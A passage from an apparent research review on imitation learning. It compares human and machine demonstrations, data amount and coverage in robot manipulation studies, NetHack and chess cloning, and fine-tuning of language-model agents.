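The layout scores are much higher than those in Zhou and colleagues' test, partly because the layout category combines moved targets with added distracting objects. Several models performed well when distractors were added but much worse when the target moved.

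The high scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy can succeed without using the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often fetched the original object. If a scene in the demonstrations always comes with the same request, the policy can predict the right actions from the scene alone, so training does little to make it use the words.

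Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST. Their figures only partly support this, since π0 did very badly when the camera was moved or the arm started in a different position. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT allow a cleaner comparison. Adding a wrist camera raised success from 16.8% to 59.7% when the outside camera was moved, without any new demonstrations. The wrist view stays the same when the outside camera moves, much as the robot-centred view in MAGICAL made new layouts look familiar.

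The 2026 model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* applies a similar idea to the actions. If a policy describes movements in fixed coordinates, moving towards a bowl can require a different command when the arm starts somewhere else. This model instead describes movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes. It scores 66.0% with changed starting positions, compared with at most 50.3% for the ten earlier models.

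Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, with no extra training, 80.03% on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 at three levels of each disturbance. Paraphrased instructions made almost no difference across the levels. Success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera's position changed, and from 59.5% to 16.5% with noise in the reported position of the gripper.

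These tests compare models that differ in design and earlier training. None of them measures how success changes with the number or source of the LIBERO demonstrations.

### An experiment that crosses amount with source

None of these benchmarks varies both the amount and the source of the data and then tests the resulting policies in new situations.

| | Amount | Source | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
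| Toyer and colleagues | 10 trajectories per task | People only | New colours, shapes, layouts and physics |
| Mediratta and colleagues, Procgen | 1 to 10 million transitions, 200 to 100,000 levels | RL policies only, of varying skill | New levels |
| Mediratta and colleagues, WebShop | 452 human trajectories; 100 to 10,000 from a policy | People and a cloned policy, in separate experiments | New instructions |
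| Chae and colleagues | 5 to 50 trajectories per expert | RL experts only | New gravity or mass |
| Gavenski and Rodrigues | 100 mazes | Solver only | New mazes |

WebShop comes closest, but it has human data at only one size, and its machine demonstrator is an imitation policy instead of an expert. Outside these benchmarks, Xu and colleagues varied both the amount and source of data and tested on an unfamiliar USB-C connector, but that is only one new object in one kind of task.

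A fuller experiment would need tasks that people can demonstrate and RL can solve. Some of MAGICAL's simpler tasks might be suitable, since people can control the robot with a keyboard and the simulator can generate new layouts. It could work as follows:

1. Train one RL expert on a very large number of layouts, and use it for every machine dataset. The expert then stays the same when the number of layouts in the data changes.
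2. Have several people record 2,500 successful trajectories on 25 layouts, 2,500 on 250 layouts and 2,500 on 2,500 layouts. Record the RL expert on exactly the same layouts, the same number of times.
3. Take smaller subsets of 25 and 250 trajectories, so that some datasets differ only in the number of trajectories and others only in the number of layouts.
4. Train the same learners on every dataset, including BC with single actions and with action chunking, because the better source can depend on the learner.
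5. Test all the policies on the same new layouts, colours and physics, count successes, and allow enough time for a policy that moves at a human pace.

A research group could realistically record the 7,500 human trajectories for each task, which would take about 83 hours at 40 seconds per attempt, the length of MAGICAL's longest tasks.

To help explain any difference between the sources, the researchers could also relabel the human trajectories with the RL expert's actions, as Xu and colleagues did, and train policies on the relabelled data. If these policies did as well on new layouts as those trained on the expert's own trajectories, the human actions would be the main problem. If they did no better than policies trained on the original human data, the states the humans visited would matter more.

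## Studies of large human datasets on real robots

Some robotics groups now record thousands of hours of demonstrations, nearly all by people, and test their policies in rooms that are not in the data. These studies provide evidence about how the amount and coverage of data affect generalisation, but little about how human data compares with data from an RL expert.

### Demonstrations, rooms and objects

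*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides the clearest evidence. The study varied the number of demonstrations, environments and objects separately, and recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. A person does the task directly with the gripper, which has a camera attached, so nobody has to move a robot from room to room.

Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot lifts a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. The researchers made three collections for each task, with 120 demonstrations per item:

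- 32 different objects in one room
- the same object in 32 rooms
- 32 rooms, each with its own object

The researchers trained 21 policies on different subsets of each collection and tested every policy 40 times with objects, rooms or both that were not in the training data. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points without knowing which policy they were watching. The researchers rescaled the totals so that 1 is a perfect score.

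Going from 1 object to 32 raised the pouring score on new objects from 0.13 to 0.94. Going from 1 room to 32 raised the score in new rooms from 0.14 to 0.96. New rooms seemed harder than new objects at first, since 8 objects were enough for a score of about 0.8 on both tasks, while 8 rooms gave 0.69 and 0.60. (The tests ran in separate batches, so this comparison is rough.)

In those figures, the number of demonstrations grows with the number of rooms. The next table separates the two, using the collection in which every room has its own object. The total number of demonstrations is roughly constant along each row. Each cell gives the pouring score, then the mouse task score.

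| Total demonstrations | 4 rooms | 8 rooms | 16 rooms | 32 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.70 |
| 450 | 0.59 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.85 |
| 900 | – | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| 1,800 | – | – | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| 3,600 | – | – | – | 0.88 / 0.92 |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations while keeping to 8 rooms brought no improvement. When there were at least 450 demonstrations, spreading the same number over more rooms helped in nearly every case. MimicGen's comparison of new scenes with noisy replays showed the same pattern, but these results come from real rooms and human recordings.

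Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over too many rooms can make a policy worse. With 225 demonstrations in total, the pouring policy did worse with 32 rooms, which got only 7 each, than with 8. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or 50 per room in each case. Recording up to four objects in each room helped when there were few rooms but made almost no difference with 16. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible and recording 50 demonstrations with one new object in each.

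Two studies did not find this plateau. In robomimic, success on the harder tasks was still rising at 200 demonstrations. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), which used scripted and RL demonstrators, the failure rate on three tasks fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. More demonstrations in one setting show more starting positions and finer corrections, which help in that setting, but they contain little information about an unfamiliar room.

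### A prediction from a fitted curve

The researchers found that the gap between a policy's score and a perfect one falls roughly as a power law in the number of rooms, objects or room–object pairs. For the mouse task with $N$ pairs, a fit to their six raw scores gives

$$1-\text{score}\;\approx\;1.263\,N^{-0.683}.$$

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the gap by $2^{-0.683}\approx 0.62$. To find how many pairs a score of 0.99 would need, set the gap to 0.01 and solve for $N$:

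$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.263}{0.01}\right)^{1/0.683}\approx 1{,}190 .$$

At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations. The paper makes the same prediction (1,191 pairs) and leaves it untested.

The prediction is sensitive to the choice of scores and formula. At 32 pairs, the curve gives a gap of 0.12, but the measured gap was 0.08, because scores had improved faster than the curve predicts over the last two doublings. A curve fitted only to the scores for 8, 16 and 32 pairs predicts that about 175 pairs would be enough. But the formula assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. If some errors remain however much data there is, a score of 0.99 may be impossible. The researchers considered adding a term for such errors but decided that six points were too few to estimate it.

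### Success in eight new rooms

The researchers tested this advice on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, using data that four people collected in one afternoon. In eight new rooms with new objects, the policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. These are strong results for 1,600 demonstrations per task, although each success rate comes from only 40 attempts, five per room. In one room, the pouring policy succeeded in only two of its five attempts.

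Besides the demonstrations, each policy used DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on a huge collection of ordinary images. Training a network of the same size from scratch on the pouring demonstrations lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.03. Demonstrations from 32 rooms were enough to teach a policy with the pretrained network to pour in a new room, but apparently too few to train the vision network itself.

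### Pooling data from many laboratories

A team can also pretrain on robot data, but this requires far more demonstrations than one group usually records. Two well-known attempts to provide them are DROID and Open X-Embodiment. DROID contains 350 hours of human demonstrations, recorded with one model of robot arm in more than 500 scenes. Open X-Embodiment combines datasets from many laboratories and contains over a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot.

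In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that DROID consists largely of simple pick-and-place tasks. They find Open X-Embodiment hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions of tasks and actions are unreliable.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested whether pooled data helps. TRI trained one policy on about 1,695 hours of demonstrations. It had collected 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and the other 1,150 came from a selection of Open X-Embodiment data. TRI then fine-tuned the policy, or continued its training, on demonstrations of a single task and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

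The evaluation was unusually careful. The team ran more than 47,000 attempts in simulation and 1,800 on real robots, with 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and test condition. On the real robots, the team switched between policies in random order, and the testers didn't know which one was in control. Testers gave every policy the same starting arrangement by lining up the objects with a picture overlaid on the live camera view. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

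Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better than the single-task ones, including on tasks that were new to the pretrained policy. Their advantage grew when conditions changed. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 with altered lighting, textures and camera positions.

The fine-tuned policies also needed less data. On a real task that involved setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. In simulation, fine-tuning matched training from scratch with less than 30% of the data.

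The team also pretrained models on a quarter, half or all of TRI's tasks, or on all of them plus Open X-Embodiment, then fine-tuned each model on five new simulated tasks. With 15% of the fine-tuning demonstrations, every increase in pretraining data produced a significant improvement. Data from other laboratories and robots was therefore useful despite its flaws, but its benefit was less clear when the team had plenty of demonstrations of the task itself. The amount and coverage of the pretraining data increased together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra hours from that of extra tasks.

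Human recordings still had familiar problems at this scale. Some demonstrations began with the robot standing still, because the operator was slow to start or the software was slow to load. In simulation, policies trained on these recordings had trouble starting to move. Removing the idle frames helped the single-task policies but, surprisingly, made the pretrained policy worse.

### What a few dozen demonstrations mean after pretraining

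Suppose a team has 25 demonstrations of a robot opening a door. A policy trained from scratch has to learn from them what a handle looks like, how the arm responds to commands, how to recover from a slip and what the task is. A pretrained policy's earlier data may already include many handles and slips, so the 25 demonstrations mainly have to show which behaviour the team wants. In that case, the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to the range of situations the policy was trained on, because most of those situations come from the earlier data.

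Allshire and colleagues' dataset, ABC-130K, has 134,806 human demonstrations (3,553 hours) of 195 tasks on a two-armed robot. A policy pretrained on it and fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations has learned from about 2,700 times as many demonstrations as were used for fine-tuning.

They tested the benefit of pretraining on four delicate tasks: taking a credit card out of a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle. For each task, they trained one policy from scratch, one after pretraining on the 3,500 hours of ABC-130K, and one after pretraining on an internal collection of 7,000 hours. The fine-tuning data was the same for all three. Policies with more pretraining data did better on every task. The two collections may differ in more than size, so the improvement from 3,500 to 7,000 hours may not be due only to the amount of data.

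ABC-130K covers a wide range of tasks but a narrow range of scenes. Its operators worked at tables enclosed on three sides by white walls, a setup the researchers chose partly to make testing more consistent. Many of the policies still worked outside the enclosure, but a robot meant to work in unfamiliar kitchens would probably need training data from more varied surroundings.

A robot with little data of its own can also benefit from data collected on another robot. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a policy trained on up to 30,000 hours of data, very little of it from one of the two robots tested. That robot had 1.2 hours of its own data for flipping objects and succeeded in 20% of attempts. It had 3.9 hours for passing objects and succeeded in 34%. These rates are low, but so little data would not normally produce a policy that works in unfamiliar situations.

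A pretrained policy still needs demonstrations of a new skill. In TRI's tests on real robots, the pretrained policy without fine-tuning was significantly worse than a single-task policy in three of eight comparisons and significantly better in none. Allshire and colleagues' pretrained policy could not fold a cardboard box. After fine-tuning on 10 more hours of box folding, all recorded under a strict procedure to keep the operators consistent, it reached only 24%.

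They got much further with a version of DAgger. In rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours, a person watched the policy fold boxes, took over when it got stuck and finished the job. The policy had already learned the general sequence, so it needed small corrections. But training on the corrections alone worked badly. The operators had recorded the original demonstrations inside the enclosure and the corrections outside it, so the policy could use the background to tell the two kinds of data apart. The enclosure walls were a misleading cue, similar to the brake light in the earlier example.

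### Unseen homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed wheeled robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. They used about 400 hours of demonstrations from such robots in about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase. The rest came from other robots and the web.

The policy was tested in three real homes that the training data did not include. The robot had 10 attempts at each of three tasks: putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. It completed most steps consistently, although the tasks had several stages and often took 2 to 5 minutes.

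To measure the effect of coverage, they trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version performed about as well as a policy whose training data included the test homes. Along with the pouring and mouse experiments, this is the best real-robot evidence that more places help even when the amount of data does not grow.

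The number of homes wasn't enough by itself. A policy trained on data from all 104 locations but without the other sources did much worse. So did one trained on data from the test homes without those sources. Black and colleagues then removed the sources one at a time:

- Removing data from fixed robot arms in other homes lowered performance significantly.
- Removing laboratory data from other robots, including Open X-Embodiment, also lowered it significantly.
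- Removing both was worse still.
- Removing web data, such as captioned images, made no significant difference to tidying. It did make the robot worse at picking up kinds of object that were absent from the robot data.

The web result makes sense, because images can show what an unfamiliar object looks like but not how to move an arm. The results for the other robots are harder to interpret, because removing a source takes away hours, places and tasks at once, and losing any of these could have caused the drop in performance.

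### Learning from everyone but copying the best

Large datasets usually combine demonstrations from many operators. Allshire and colleagues studied how this affects T-shirt folding. Their most prolific operator took 59 seconds per shirt on average, while another took 205 seconds and folded less neatly.

One remedy is to train only on the best operator's data, which the researchers tried with 19.5 hours of it. They also trained a policy on everyone's data, adding the operator's identity to the written instruction so that a user could later ask for a particular person's style. Each policy made 10 attempts.

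| Training data | Instruction during the test | Mean score (out of 5) | Shirts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no identities | task only | 3.8 | 4 |
| Fast operator only | task only | 3.3 | 2 |
| Everyone, with identities | task only | 4.4 | 6 |
| Everyone, with identities | task and fast operator | 4.6 | 8 |
| Everyone, with identities | task and slow operator | 4.0 | 5 |

Filtering made the policy worse, but labelling improved it. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' result on mixing operators, because they compared equal numbers of demonstrations, whereas filtering here removed most of the data. Labels could offer the benefits of both approaches, since the policy keeps the coverage of the whole dataset and the label specifies which pace to follow.

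Ten attempts are too few to be confident about this, though. If two policies were equally good, a difference as large as 8 successes to 4 would occur about 17% of the time.

### Results from 2026 with thousands of hours

Several groups have since tested a much wider range of data. *GE-Act 2.0* reports that, on the robot with more data, success at unfamiliar manipulation tasks rose from 17.1% with 300 hours to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. There was no sign of a plateau, but the robot still failed more than half the time after a hundredfold increase in data. The versions with more data also used more computing power, so data may not account for the whole gain.

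Robot data is expensive to collect, so other groups add videos of people working with their own hands. These videos don't include robot actions, so software has to supply a substitute. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares estimates of the hand's motion with "latent actions", which are learned codes for what changes between video frames. The robot data stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on three real tasks with 20 attempts at each.

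| Labels for the human video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand motion | 55.0 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Latent actions (DreamDojo) | 55.0 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Latent actions (LAPT-Scale) | 55.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

With hand-motion labels, the last 2,000 hours of video appear to undo the whole gain because successes on a single task, which involved a cup, dropped from 20 out of 20 to 8. The other two tasks barely changed. A drop on one task is too little evidence to conclude that more video is harmful, but the results do suggest that label quality matters more as the dataset grows.

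The value of human video may also depend on how much robot data goes with it. *UniWAM* (2026) found that adding as many hours of human video as there were of robot data hindered learning when there was little robot data and helped when there was a lot. The paper suggests that a small dataset doesn't contain enough for the model to connect human hands with robot grippers.

Other studies report that validation loss changes smoothly as the amount of data grows. *EgoScale* (2026) found an almost perfectly linear relationship between loss and the logarithm of the amount of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *IronMind* (2026) found a similar trend from 250 to 10,000 hours.

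As in simulation, though, loss did not reliably predict success. *EgoScale* reports that loss predicted real-robot performance well, but Allshire and colleagues found no significant correlation between validation loss and real-robot success across their policies. The error in the predicted actions did correlate with success, but a lower error does not always mean better performance. In the pouring experiments, a method of adapting the vision network that needed less compute gave a lower action error than full training (0.0049 against 0.006) but a much worse score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

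The largest datasets belong to companies. *Physical AI* cites a blog post in which the company Generalist AI describes more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data. According to the post, models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. The size of the network, as well as the data, can therefore cause a plateau.

Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of human data, recorded with hand-held grippers in more than 1,700 settings, and then on a smaller amount of robot data. Xin Wenhui (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site IT168 that the model ranked first on the RoboDojo benchmark, but with an average success rate of only 13.93%. The previous best was 8.80%.

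### Few trials, mixed operators and private data

Attempts on real robots take time, so most of these success rates come from small samples. If a policy succeeds in 5 attempts out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 25 successes out of 50, as in TRI's tests, the range is still 37% to 63%. Reliably detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 attempts with each policy. TRI's team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

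Even their own intervals don't account for variation between training runs. They tested one trained copy of each policy, and another copy trained on identical data could do better or worse. After the tests, they also found that a software error had incorrectly rescaled some of the pretraining data. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions but had hurt the pretrained policy's performance when conditions changed.

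Human operators are harder to control than software because they get better with practice, choose their own pace and may work on different tasks. A larger dataset therefore often has a different mixture of skill as well. Park and Levine also point out that in studies with only 50 to 300 demonstrations per task, nobody can tell whether more data would have fixed a policy that fails.

None of the large studies includes a comparable amount of data from RL experts, so it is unclear whether the advantage Xu and colleagues found for RL data on a handful of tasks would hold across hundreds of tasks and homes.

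To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its coverage, researchers would need to retrain policies on chosen parts of a dataset, which outsiders also can't do when the dataset is private. ABC-130K is public and includes an anonymous identity for each operator and the time of each demonstration. Researchers could use it to compare policies trained on the same number of hours from one operator and from twenty, or from the same operators before and after months of practice.

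## Records of game play and demonstrations for language-model agents

Computers can log games and desktop work automatically, so far more recordings exist of these activities than of robot tasks. Researchers can therefore train on billions of steps, and some tasks have both human and machine demonstrations.

### Human and bot games of NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game from 1987 in which the player has to descend through a dungeon, find an amulet and return to the surface. Winning can take people years. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so any test of a policy uses levels that were not in its training data.

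Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) released two large sets of recorded NetHack games in *Dungeons and Data*. One comes from people playing on a public server between 2009 and 2020, and the other from AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a 2021 competition for NetHack-playing software.

| | Human games | AutoAscend games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Transitions | 9.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
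| Demonstrators | 48,454 | 1 |
| Actions recorded | no | yes |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |

Most human games end early, but the human mean is high because a minority are long and successful, including about 22,000 wins. AutoAscend plays much better than a typical player on the server but much worse than an expert, so neither source is better overall.

BC trained on the bot's games scored 554 on average, and a version trained on the human games scored 5.4. This hundredfold gap is weak evidence of how useful people are as demonstrators, because the server that recorded the human games stored what appeared on the screen but not the keys that players pressed. Hambro and colleagues had to train a second model to predict each keypress from two consecutive screens. That model was trained on games played by a policy that pressed random keys and reached only a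 tiny part of the game, so it probably mislabelled most skilled play, and BC then learned to copy those labels. AutoAscend's recordings contain both screens and keypresses, so they would probably be better training data for the labelling model.

The human data added little even when the policy was also trained with reinforcement learning (RL). RL alone scored 868, RL with the human data scored 884, and RL with the bot's data scored 1,282.

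### Why clones of the bot fell short

The clone scored 554, only about 5% of AutoAscend's score, even though it had billions of AutoAscend's steps to learn from. Two later studies examined whether more data would close the gap.

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) trained policies on between 10 and 100,000 games played by the AutoAscend bot. Scores rose at first, then levelled off at about 1,000 points, compared with about 8,500 for the bot. The paper concludes that more of the bot's games will not be enough to close the gap.

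Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, got much better results. They collected about 55 billion transitions from AutoAscend and increased network size along with the data. Their best clone scored 7,784 as a monk, one of the game's 13 starting roles. Monks are easier to play, so the fairest comparison is with AutoAscend's own average under the same conditions.

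| | Transitions available | Role | Best clone | AutoAscend | Clone's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambro and colleagues | 3.5 billion | all | 554 | 10,105 | 5% |
| Hambro and colleagues | monk games only | monk | 1,058 | 17,274 | 6% |
| Piterbarg and colleagues | 3.2 billion | all | 1,318 | 8,556 | 15% |
| Tuyls and colleagues | 55 billion | monk | 7,784 | 17,274 | 45% |

The plateau at 1,000 was partly due to limited training time. Piterbarg and colleagues trained every policy for 48 hours on a single graphics processor, which is too little to make full use of a larger dataset. Their larger network also did worse than the smaller one, which they attribute to overfitting.

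To choose their network sizes, Tuyls and colleagues found the size that scored best at each of a range of computing budgets and fitted a curve through the results. On a fixed budget, a small network can train on many samples and a large one on few, and an intermediate size scores best. For a budget of $C$ operations, the best number of parameters grew roughly as $C^{0.51}$ and the best number of samples as $C^{0.49}$. With a hundred times as much computing power, the best network should therefore be about ten times as large and train on about ten times as many samples. Validation loss also predicted scores well, unlike in several of the robot studies.

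But Tuyls and colleagues' curve for NetHack levels off well below the score of the bot, AutoAscend. On Atari games, where the demonstrators were RL experts, clones reached the expert's score in seven of the eight games. The results probably differ because an Atari screen shows nearly everything the expert uses, while AutoAscend also uses its inventory, which earlier datasets left out, and a record of what happened thousands of steps ago. This mismatch between what the expert uses and what the learner sees weakens Foster and colleagues' guarantee for BC. Giving the learner a longer history lowered its validation loss up to about 4,096 steps, and adding the inventory lowered it again. Tuyls and colleagues measured only how these two changes affected the loss, so we don't know how many points they would add.

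AutoAscend switches between 11 strategies, such as fighting, eating and exploring, but ordinary recordings don't include which one is active. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded the active strategy at every step and trained policies to predict it before predicting the action. This raised a recurrent network's score from 658 to 931 but lowered their transformer-based network's score from 1,318 to 1,151. They suggest that the extra labels help networks that underfit the data and hurt those that overfit it.

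In all these experiments, every additional game brings a new dungeon, so the amount and coverage of the data grow together. The source stays the same, so the experiments are good evidence that a clone trained on a very large dataset from one consistent demonstrator can still play far worse than that demonstrator.

### Newer NetHack results

No higher score from cloning alone seems to have appeared since. Tuyls and colleagues list one higher result, 10,588, from a policy trained by cloning and then improved with RL. In most later work, agents learn from practice. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports RL scores that were still rising after 30 billion samples, and *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), also on RL, still calls the game unsolved. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language-model agents played 2,460 games and improved by reflecting on records of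 their own play.

Scores also overstate progress in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes high-scoring agents from the 2021 competition that stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Piterbarg and colleagues' clones reached dungeon level 1.1 to 1.4 on average, compared with 3.1 for AutoAscend. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore uses both the score and a measure of progress based on human games. Human recordings can evidently help judge a policy even when they lack the actions needed to train one.

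### How a chess model can outplay its teachers

Clones can also outperform their demonstrators, although the NetHack clones did not. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose their most likely move.

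That last condition matters. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data, and player $i$ chooses move $a$ in position $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a\mid s)$. A network that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their policies, and if it picks moves with those probabilities, its expected reward $R$ is also an average:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a\mid s),\qquad R(\bar\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\pi_i).$$

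An average cannot exceed its largest member, so this network cannot beat the best player. (Here the reward is a score for each move, and all the players face the same positions.)

Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

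$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ nothing changes, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the model always picks the most likely move.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each play the best move in two of three positions and blunder in the other, Ann in the first, Ben in the second and Cal in the third. Each is right 67% of the time. In every position, two of the three play the best move, so the model gives it a probability of 2/3 and the blunder 1/3. At a temperature of $\tau=0.25$, these probabilities are raised to the fourth power and rescaled. Their ratio becomes 16 to 1, so the model plays the best move 94% of the time. At temperatures near zero, it almost always does. A low temperature therefore acts as a majority vote, and the model chooses the best move more often than any of the three players it learned from.

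The vote fails when the players make the same mistake. The table shows how often the model plays the best move, assuming every player who misses it chooses the same wrong move.

| Players who know the best move | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.25$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 67% | 94% | 100% |
| One of three | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model worse if two of the three players make the same mistake. If all three make it, changing the temperature doesn't help, and no number of additional games from the same players would help either.

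### Where the vote works

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked diversity. Players rated up to 1000 make many different mistakes, which cancel out, while better players choose more similar moves. They measured how much the moves varied in about 3,000 common positions and found that variation fell as the rating limit rose. This supports their explanation, but all three networks had about 50 million parameters and played without seeing the board, so about 1500 could also be the highest rating such a network can reach.

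A low temperature helped mainly in a few positions, but avoiding an occasional blunder can decide a game. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, though by more than 5 points in some positions.

The proofs assume unlimited data that covers every position. Real chess games rarely repeat a position after about move 15, so there are usually not several recorded moves from the same position to count as votes, and the network has to apply what it learned from similar positions. The assumption also rules out the problem that Sriraman and colleagues identified, in which a noisy demonstrator's mistakes leave the later part of a task missing from the data.

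A majority vote can also do harm when demonstrators differ for good reasons. It removes random mistakes, but it also removes rare, essential actions, such as turning the latch after a long pause. Guo and colleagues' robot operators worked at different speeds, and neither speed was a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that this process removes errors. They present no evidence that the network finds ideas none of its players had.

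### Fine-tuning agents is behavioural cloning

A language-model agent receives an instruction, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers often train such agents by supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions, which is BC under another name. The state is everything in the session so far, and the action is the text that the agent writes next, including its reasoning and its tool calls. If an action consists of the tokens (pieces of text) $w_1,w_2,\dots$, its log-probability is a sum:

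$$\log \pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{j}\log\pi(w_j\mid s,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}).$$

The BC objective given earlier is to maximise this sum over recorded actions. Researchers usually call the method distillation when a stronger model generated the text.

The agent differs from most of the robot policies in two ways. It can read its own history, which makes non-Markovian demonstrations easier to copy. It also has knowledge from earlier training on much of the web, just as a pretrained robot policy has knowledge from its own earlier training.

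### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results looked excellent at first, as human raters judged about 70% of their best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

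On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, more imitation data brought little or no improvement and sometimes lowered scores. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their factual errors. Scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model.

The range of tasks the data covers explains part of this. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 generated questions and answers similar to those in one factual test, its accuracy on that test rose sharply, nearly matching ChatGPT's. But imitating a model's behaviour more broadly would have needed a far larger and more varied dataset than anyone had collected.

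### Seventy-eight sessions with GPT-5

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for small datasets of agent sessions. It fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 sessions of software development and research. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5. When fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset instead, GLM-4.5 scored only 47.8.

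The 78 sessions average about 42,000 tokens each, for a total of about 3.3 million. GPT-5 was the main demonstrator. It did the reasoning and called the tools, while four doctoral students gave it feedback and repeated each task until it succeeded. Training on these sessions is therefore distillation from a stronger model with human supervision, not learning from a few human demonstrations.

AgencyBench is also close to the training data. Xiao and colleagues recorded the sessions in the same command-line program that they used for the test, and several of them built the benchmark. The example user query in their paper, a request to build the board game Gomoku, is also one of the ten test tasks. It isn't clear whether that query was in the training set. If it was, the overlap would matter a great deal because there are only ten tasks.

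Seven scores from other coding and tool-use tests are a better guide to generalisation. The last column of the table averages them.

| Fine-tuning data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | Average of seven other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench sessions | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| Web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| Code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

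The gain from the 78 sessions shrinks from 28 points on AgencyBench to 3.5 on the other tests, and to about 1 point when the models had no access to the command-line program. The paper reports a larger advantage, 57.2 against 43.0, because its averages include the AgencyBench results. (By the same method, the individual scores average 54.0, not 57.2.)

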